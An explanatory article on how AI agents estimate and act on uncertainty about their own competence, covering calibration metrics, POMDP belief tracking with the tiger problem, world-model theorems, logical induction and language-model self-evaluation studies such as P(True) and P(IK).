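# How AI agents reason about their own uncertainty

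## What it means for an agent to know how uncertain it is

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and using it to choose the next action. Most current agents run on a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Self-uncertainty is an agent's estimate of how likely its own answer, belief or action is to be right. Psychologists study how people make such estimates as part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to control behaviour. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on the narrower problem of checking stated probabilities against outcomes.

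Knowing how uncertain it is matters most to an agent when its goal is open-ended. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) found no agreement in machine learning on what "open-ended" means. It proposed a minimal definition, in which an open-ended process keeps producing, without limit, things that an observer would consider new. For an agent working on a single assignment, it is enough to use the term more loosely, for a goal that has no fixed list of steps and no clear finishing point, so the agent must choose its own subgoals.

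### One instruction, several judgments

Suppose the owner of a software project gives an agent write access and a single instruction, to make the project more reliable. One test fails about once in twenty runs for no obvious reason, and the old payment module has no tests at all. The agent first has to choose a subgoal. Rewriting the payment module might do the most good, but only if the agent can do it without breaking payments, so it has to rank subgoals by its chance of success as well as by their benefit. Then it has to decide whether to start or to investigate. Spending an hour on the error logs is useful only if the findings could change the plan. Only the owner knows whether "reliable" means fewer crashes or fewer wrong charges, so the agent should ask. It also has to decide when to stop. No test can establish that the project has become reliable, so the agent has to judge how likely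 its fixes are to hold and how likely it is to find anything more by searching.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the smaller example of a flight-booking agent that must either finalise a reservation or ask the customer about dates, budget and layovers. If the agent is unsure early on, it should look for more information, and each reply or database query may then remove some of its doubt. A language model answering a single quiz question has no chance to gather information this way.

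To choose what to do next, an agent needs to know why it is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's uncertainty by source and pairs each source with a response. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask for clarification. If a fact is missing or outdated, it should search or hand the question to someone else. If a tool is unreliable, it can repeat the query or check another source, and if an early mistake has spread through later steps, it has to roll back and plan again. An agent can't choose among these responses from a single confidence figure. It might be 60% sure because the owner was vague, in which case it should ask the owner, or because it has never seen the payment library it has to use, in which case it should search or hand the question off.

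### Four abilities

"Knowing how uncertain one is" covers at least four abilities: having a usable signal of uncertainty, reporting it, acting on it, and updating it with experience. An agent has a usable signal if one of its internal states differs, on average, between the cases the agent gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Evidence from animals, people and language models suggests that having such a signal does not guarantee the other three abilities.

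An agent's stated confidence can leave out some of the information it has about its own uncertainty. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that studies consistently find that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states. Animals can act on their confidence without putting it into words. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward after decisions in which they have more confidence, a pattern that closely matches the explicit confidence reports of humans and monkeys.

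*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that language models can judge their own performance to a limited extent but generally do not reliably change their strategy in response. In one study it covers, a model's internal activations contained information that could improve decisions about when to call a tool, but the researchers had to train a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to use it.

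The clearest demonstrations of updating come from people. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, volunteers did short blocks of a perceptual task, sometimes with feedback and sometimes without. Their sense of how well they were doing overall followed changes in their accuracy from block to block, even when the difficulty had not changed. *The future of metacognition research* describes a hierarchy of such judgments: a student's confidence in one exam answer informs an estimate of the whole exam, which informs a belief about academic aptitude, and influence may also run back down. By the same logic, three failed attempts on the payment module should lower the software agent's confidence in a fourth, and perhaps in its grasp of payment code generally. Liu and colleagues report that language models in one set of experiments, unlike the human participants, struggled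 to adjust their confidence after seeing their past performance.

Psychologists use a coarser division, into monitoring (forming the judgment) and control (using it). Google DeepMind adopted this division in its 2026 framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties that they think a generally intelligent system needs. One is metacognition, which they split into knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring (which includes estimating the chance that an action will succeed) and control (which includes correcting errors). They warn that existing benchmarks cover metacognition poorly. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists it among the five abilities with the largest evaluation gap, alongside learning, attention,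 executive functions and social cognition. The framework covers what a system can accomplish, not the mechanisms behind it, so it would not detect a signal of uncertainty that never reached the system's words or actions.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about oneself

An agent needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to. Researchers call this a world model, though definitions vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and distinguishes it from a policy, the rule by which an agent selects its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that allows proofs. Under this definition, a world model estimates the probability $p$ that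 the environment moves from one given state to another when the agent takes a given action. It supplies an estimate $\hat p$ for every such move, with an error that stays within a known bound.

Their theorem concerns agents that can complete sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent. The proof puts a series of either-or goals to the agent. Each choice reveals which option gives the agent the better odds, and from enough choices an observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities to within

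$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

So a competent enough agent must contain a world model, even if nobody designed one into it. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the model's probability estimate for a fifty-fifty event is at most about 0.11. For an event with a 1% chance, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can be this capable and still have little idea how often a rare failure occurs. The theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though randomised agents yield a less accurate model.

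None of this amounts to self-uncertainty. The recovered model contains probabilities of events in the world, and an outside observer works out how far off they might be. The proof doesn't require the agent to have any estimate of its own error. An agent can be unsure about an event without doubting the probability it assigns, as when it puts a coin's chance of heads at 50% and is certain of that figure.

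Doubt about one's own competence is another kind of uncertainty. Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer is the better plan; if engineers are scarce, the robot may do better to try the repair. They model both difficulties as transition probabilities, because the repair is a predetermined series of actions. A language-model agent has no such series. It may know that removing a timing error would fix the unreliable test, and roughly how to remove it, without knowing whether the forty lines it is about to write will be correct. One could include the agent's own future behaviour in its world model, and for some purposes that is probably the right approach, but the model would then have to predict the agent as well as the software.

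Such a prediction also depends on when the agent makes it. In-advance confidence is an estimate, made before the attempt, of whether it will succeed, and it helps the agent decide whether to try, investigate or ask. After-the-fact confidence is an estimate of whether the finished answer or work is correct, and it helps the agent decide whether to submit, check again or stop. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats both as the probability of success on the task, given different information. The in-advance estimate is based on the task description and the existing code, and the after-the-fact estimate on the finished patch.

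### Scoring confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. It is a crude measure, because an agent that is too sure on hard tasks and too doubtful on easy ones can average out to zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

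$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high that confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

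These measures can give very different results. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at five. The first puts its chance of success at 50% every time. The second puts it at 99% on each task where it succeeds and 90% on each where it fails.

| Agent | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Says 99% on successes, 90% on failures | 0.445 | 0.455 | 0.405 | 1 |
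| The 99%-or-90% agent after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The always-50% agent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. The 99%-or-90% agent is badly overconfident, yet it gives 99% to every attempt that succeeds and 90% to every attempt that fails. Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities in light of past results. In its simplest form, it replaces each stated figure with the past success rate for that figure. For the 99%-or-90% agent, 99% becomes 100% and 90% becomes 0%, which makes its scores perfect. For the always-50% agent, the figure stays at 50%. A rule based only on the stated number must treat all tasks with the same number alike, so it cannot supply discrimination the agent lacked.

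Kaddour and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex review patches that the same model had written for 100 programming tasks. On average, the agent estimated a 73% chance that a patch was correct, but only 35% were. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts every prediction using one fitted S-shaped curve, cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank correct patches above incorrect ones, stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the predictions. The corrected estimates are about right on average but still do little to distinguish good patches from bad ones.

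Both properties matter once the agent has to act. Suppose a working change to the payment module gains one unit and a broken one loses four. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. The 99%-or-90% agent, trusting its own figures, goes ahead on all ten tasks and ends 15 units down. The always-50% agent never goes ahead and ends at zero. After recalibration, the 99%-or-90% agent takes only the five tasks it will complete and gains five units. Unequal losses also make confidence reports harder to interpret. Steyvers and Peters note that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy for an observer whose rewards make some errors worse than others.

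These measures have weaknesses. ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which of two methods looks better. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that a general preference for high or low ratings does not affect AUROC. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that such a preference can affect a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy. For recalibration, Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as later cases. But an agent that chooses its own subgoals keeps moving on to new kinds of task, so a correction learned on test repairs may not hold for payment code.

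Good calibration on single steps also doesn't guarantee good calibration on a whole job. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on each, and multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance of finishing the task. But the true chance is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Steps in real projects also share causes. For example, if an agent misreads the payment module, that mistake can spoil every change that relies on it. To estimate its chances on the whole job, an agent has to keep track of what its steps have in common.

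## A planner that tracks its own beliefs

In planning theory, an agent can maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in, to keep track of what its steps have in common. In one possible situation, the software agent has misread the payment module. If one of its changes to the module fails, a misreading becomes more probable, and the agent should be less confident in its other changes there.

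The standard framework for this kind of planning is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation the agent might then make. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets information about the state through observations and never sees it directly.

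Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) presented the framework to artificial-intelligence researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drawing on earlier work in operations research. They stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world, because in general every action does both. For example, releasing a small change to the payment module alters the software and also shows whether payments still go through.

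### The tiger problem

In a well-known game, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen first. It then hears the tiger behind the tiger's actual door 85% of the time and behind the other door 15% of the time. In the original game, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues. A single round, which ends when the agent opens a door, is easier to calculate.

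After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ once it is there. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum is simply the old belief. The agent starts out giving each door a 50% chance. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there becomes

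$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second sound from the left raises this to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2) \approx 0.970$. A second sound from the right would have brought it back to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other, not on their order or total number. In general, once an agent has correctly computed its belief state, it can learn nothing more about the present state from its history.

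If a door is safe with probability $p$, opening it earns $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ points on average. After one sound, $p = 0.85$ and the average is −6.5, or −7.5 including the point deducted for listening. The agent needs to be about 91% sure to break even on opening a door, so at 85% it should wait until one side has a larger lead. If it waits for a lead of $k$, it opens the right door with probability $P_k = 0.85^k/(0.85^k + 0.15^k)$ and, by a standard result on random walks, listens $k(2P_k - 1)/0.7$ times on average.

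| Lead before opening | Chance of the safe door | Average listens | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

An agent should gather more information only if doing so raises its expected reward by more than the points it loses in gathering it. At a lead of two, opening a door earns 6.7 points on average, while listening until the lead reaches three earns 7.8 after the points for the extra listening are deducted. At a lead of three, opening a door earns 9.4 on average. Complete certainty would earn 10, so further information could add at most 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point deducted for each listen.

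When the agent should stop listening also depends on what else it could do with its time. In the repeated game, where later rewards count for less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best rule is to open at a lead of two, because listening longer delays the next round. Counting each listen and each opening as one step, opening at a lead of two earns about 1.08 points a step, compared with about 0.98 at a lead of three. If only two steps are left, the best plan is to listen first however sure the agent is, because opening a door would move the tiger and the agent wouldn't know where it was for the last step.

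An agent can follow these rules without representing a probability, just by counting how far one side is ahead. Such an agent acts well on its uncertainty but has no confidence figure to report. If its hearing is less accurate, it needs a larger lead. At 65% accuracy, the best rule in the repeated game requires a lead of five. The game is also a good test of trained agents because the correct belief is known exactly at every step. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses it, with hearing accuracies of 80% and 70%, to study whether what a neural network learns matches the ideal belief state. Some language-model agents write out an explicit belief state as they work on long research tasks.

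### The cost of misjudging oneself

Now suppose the agent's hearing is still 85% accurate but the agent believes it is 99.5% accurate. After one sound, it is 99.5% sure where the tiger is. It calculates that opening the other door will earn 9.45 points on average. Certainty would earn 10, so listening again could add at most 0.55 points, less than the one point deducted for each listen. It therefore opens the door, expecting to average +8.45 for the round, but it averages −7.5. Its only error is overestimating its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. With the correct figure, it would average +5.2.

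Underconfidence does less harm in this game if the agent has to play. An agent that believes its hearing is only 65% accurate waits for a lead of four and earns 4.2 points, one fewer than it could. But it expects to lose almost 10 points a round even with its best play, so if it could walk away, it would give up a game in which it could earn 5.2 points. Declining to answer or act because confidence is too low is called abstention, and it helps only if the low confidence is justified.

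The planner is calibrated only because Kaelbling and colleagues assume that it computes its beliefs from a correct model, which makes those beliefs the true probabilities. One number in that model, the accuracy of the agent's hearing, describes the agent itself. Zhu observes that a world model only has to reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. For an agent that has to decide when to stop checking, its own reliability is one of those properties.

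The same thing happens with the software project's unreliable test, which fails once in twenty runs. Suppose the agent attempts a repair and the test then passes twenty times in a row. An unrepaired test would do that about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). If the agent was 50% confident in its repair beforehand, it should now be 74% sure that the repair worked. If it was 95% confident, it should now be 98% sure. The difference comes entirely from the agent's opinion of its own skill.

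### Learning how well it hears

The agent can learn its own accuracy as it plays. In *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau make the unknown accuracy part of the hidden state. For each position of the tiger, their agent counts correct and incorrect sounds and estimates its accuracy from the proportion. It begins with counts of five correct and three incorrect, which give an estimate of 62.5%, while the true accuracy is 85%. Since it can't see the tiger, it doesn't know which count to raise after a sound, so it keeps track of both possibilities and the probability of each.

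The agent updates these counts using only what it hears, so it learns how accurate its hearing is from how well the sounds agree. In the simplest case, where hearing is equally accurate for both doors, a single sound leaves the estimate at 62.5%. A second sound from the same side raises it to 64.3%, because accurate hearing makes agreement more likely. A second sound from the other side lowers it to 60%.

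Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 simulations, the agent's model and score both improved. The calculation grows quickly because the number of combinations of tiger position and counts can double at every step. Ross and colleagues therefore had the agent discard most of the combinations, and in the tiger problem it did well when it kept only the two most probable. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead draws a limited number of candidate models from the agent's prior. Its tiger agent initially expected to mishear 37.5% of the time, when the true figure was 15%. With 100 candidates, it scored nearly as well as an agent that knew the true figure and far better than one that never revised its first estimate.

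Agreement among sounds cannot show whether the agent hears well, because an ear that is wrong 85% of the time produces as much agreement as one that is right 85% of the time. The initial counts of five and three lead the agent to assume its hearing is more likely good than bad. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) avoids the problem by assuming an error rate of at most 50%. Its agent's average shortfall per round, compared with the best possible play, then shrinks with experience. Without such an assumption or an outside check on the results, an agent that judges itself by its own consistency will miss any mistake it makes consistently.

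### What competence implies about the world model

These agents start with a world model, or with most of one. Richens and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from an agent's competence to the model it must contain. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent meets their regret condition if, for every goal with up to $n$ subgoals,

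$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the maximum is over all possible policies, and $\delta$ is the failure rate relative to the best policy. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent plans or that its preferences are consistent.

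An observer can estimate a transition probability by watching where the agent's choices switch. Suppose an action produces a certain outcome 30% of the time, and the agent must take that action ten times from the same state. It can aim for at most $r$ occurrences of the outcome or for more than $r$, and its first move shows which it has chosen. When $r$ is 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. When $r$ is 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches to that. The observer can infer from this switch alone that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More repetitions narrow the range, but an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it.

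The theorem's error bound is demanding even for weak agents if they can handle long goals. An agent guaranteed to do only a tenth as well as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.9$), on goals with up to 1,001 subgoals, must still contain a model that estimates the probability of a fifty-fifty event to within about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also recovered models with a low average error from agents that broke the regret condition by failing completely at some goals. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

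Richens and colleagues prove that the result is different when the agent must reach its goal on its next move. In that case, even a perfect agent's behavior reveals nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, so it behaves the same whether two actions have success rates of 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. This knowledge is like confidence that discriminates well but is badly calibrated. An agent can use it to pick the most promising of several repairs, but not to judge whether any of them is worth attempting.

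### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Most importantly, the agent may not know where its model is wrong, because the error bound depends on the true probability and the true failure rate, and the agent may know neither.

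Meeting the regret condition isn't evidence of such self-knowledge, partly because the condition counts successes and ignores points lost. The agent that opens a door after one sound finds the safe door 85% of the time. An agent that listened for long enough would find it almost every time, so the first agent's $\delta$ on this goal is only about 0.15. That makes it fairly competent by the regret condition, but it still loses 7.5 points a round on average because it doesn't know how unreliable its hearing is.

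A variant of the theorem covers an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same method then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. An observer who knew the real probabilities could identify where the model is wrong, but the agent can't make that comparison without further evidence.

The extended theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the test goals refer to the real states, and an agent can pursue them optimally by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities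 at all. So the extension is of little use for an agent with an open-ended goal, which has to recognise success, or at least progress, to know when to stop.

Extending the proof to agents that act at random requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that had to do only half as well as the best could choose its first move by tossing a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

### Possibilities the agent hasn't listed

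The tiger agent knows every state its world could be in. Ross and colleagues relax the assumption that an agent knows the probabilities, but they still take the sets of states, actions and observations to be finite and known in advance. But nobody can give the software agent a complete list of the ways a project might be unreliable.

Suppose there is a tiger behind both doors, a state missing from the agent's model, and each sound comes from the left or the right at random. One side will eventually lead by three by chance, after nine listens on average, where the agent would have expected about four. The agent is then 99.5% sure that the other door is safe, so it opens that door and finds a tiger. More listening would not have helped, because the missing state starts with zero probability and Bayes' rule cannot raise it.

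The long wait was a clue that the agent's model was wrong. In the model, two consecutive sounds agree about three-quarters of the time, but here they agree only half the time. To use this clue, the agent has to test the whole model against its observations as well as update its beliefs within the model. It could also reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but to apply Bayes' rule, it then needs the probability of each observation under that hypothesis, which is hard to supply for a possibility it can't describe.

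An agent's competence can also change while it works. Ross and colleagues' counting method treats accuracy as fixed, so its estimate adjusts slowly. If an agent has identified 85 of 100 sounds correctly and its accuracy then drops to 60%, another 50 sounds will lower its estimate only to about 77%, even if it learns the truth about each one. The software agent's skill may drop when it moves to an unfamiliar library and rise as it reads the code. It could give more weight to recent results, which makes the estimate noisier, or keep a separate estimate for each kind of task, as some agents that choose their own goals learn to do.

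### Doubt that more thinking would remove

An agent can be uncertain even when it has all the information it needs. The software agent can read every line of its patch and the surrounding code, and still not have worked out whether the patch handles a particular input, even though the answer follows from those lines. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this logical uncertainty, and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which requires observation to resolve. In their example, someone knows what program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. The uncertainty is empirical if they haven't seen the input, and logical if the program checks whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even and they haven't done the calculation.

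Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of doubt. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The tiger calculation is idealised in the same way, since it penalises the agent for listening but not for thinking. In larger problems, the thinking is the hard part. Ross and colleagues note that exact methods for solving POMDPs are usually impractical except in very small domains, so a real planner will often be unsure whether it has found the best plan.

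Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow deductive process proves claims one after another while traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is any strategy that an efficient program can carry out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

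Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader can keep selling it shares at a profit. To avoid being exploited, the reasoner must lower its price towards 10 cents, unless it finds a quick way to predict the digits. It can lower the price long before anyone has calculated those digits.

A similar argument shows that logical induction cannot permanently rule out a claim that its axioms cannot refute. Suppose a trader with $1 buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that an ordinary prediction market that pays out on proof would measure only whether a claim is provable.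 Logical induction instead values shares across all the worlds consistent with what the deductive process has established so far, so an unprovable claim may still have a price above zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets their criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would choose not to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade. They show that any reasoner that meets the criterion achieves a form of calibration, comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

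The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. Like any computable reasoner whose beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, it also can't be guaranteed to approach certainty about every true generalisation, such as "this function never fails, whatever the input", as it checks more instances.

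Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent what to think about. With an hour left, the software agent has to choose between reasoning through its patch, running more tests and submitting the work. Logical induction gives the agent a way to assign a probability to the patch being correct, but it has no equivalent of the tiger agent's rule for deciding whether another listen is worth losing a point.

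## Asking a language model whether it knows the answer

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether those probabilities also carry information about whether the model's answers are right. The Anthropic study used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the paper's two measures, P(True) and P(IK).

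### Judging an answer after giving it

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions and gave each option a letter, so that the model could answer with a single token such as "(B)" instead of splitting its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including some they found difficult. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because the model chose that option too rarely when all the other answers were wrong.

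The researchers therefore asked about one answer at a time. After the model answers a question, they give it the question again with its own answer and ask it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, school mathematics problems and short Python programs.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved AUROC less. For short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50% than its answers overall. Models of every size judged a smaller model's answers more accurately than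 their own, probably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. P(True), by contrast, is estimated after an answer has been proposed. The model needs training to estimate P(IK). For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the target for that question was two-thirds. They added an output to the model and trained it to predict these targets.

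P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. For example, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A high P(IK) may also mean only that a question is easy for everyone, which needs a separate test.

To see whether P(IK) would transfer, the researchers trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word and Python problems. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

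| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination transferred better than calibration. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On missing words, its score was much worse than 0.25 because P(IK) was low for almost every question. The Brier scores for school mathematics overstate how well the model judged its own knowledge, because it failed most of those problems and could score well just by predicting failure.

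The version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on the mathematics problems, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident on them. An agent that starts an unfamiliar kind of work therefore can't assume its confidence will be wrong in the same direction as before.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although its training had included only bare questions. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK), and incorrect hints raised it by less. Hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it.

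### What human feedback did to calibration

Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models after this training, their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward, which makes the probabilities too extreme.

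A single adjustment corrected most of the problem. Raising the "temperature" to $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

which flattens the distribution when $T$ is above 1. At $T = 2.5$, the setting the researchers used, a 99% probability on one of two options becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%. The same setting worked on three different tests, so the training seems to have exaggerated the model's probabilities in a fairly uniform way. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment can repair.

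### Three measurements of one answer

Methods for measuring a model's confidence in an answer use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or verbal confidence, which the model states in words or numbers. One worked example in the prompts used by Kadavath and colleagues includes the question of who the third president of the United States was (Thomas Jefferson) and five attempted answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, Jefferson, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington.

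Suppose the model's token probabilities match those attempts, with 40% on "Thomas Jefferson" and 20% each on "Jefferson", "James Monroe" and "George Washington". Its most likely answer has a probability of only 40%, although the model has a 60% chance of naming the right man. Token probabilities mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. The model calculates them anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but companies often don't reveal them. P(True) also uses token probabilities, and it avoids the wording problem by reducing the choice to "(A)" or "(B)", but it requires a second query.

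The sampling approach asks the question several times and measures how much the answers agree, without needing access to the model's internals. One measure is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of samples giving answer $i$. It is zero when every sample is the same and rises as the answers vary more. For example, three of five answers might name Jefferson, two of them in identical words, while the other two answers differ in meaning from these and from each other. The entropy is 1.92 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing. Grouping the three Jefferson answers lowers the entropy to 1.37 bits. If all five answers named Jefferson in different words, the entropy would be 2.32 bits by wording and zero by meaning.

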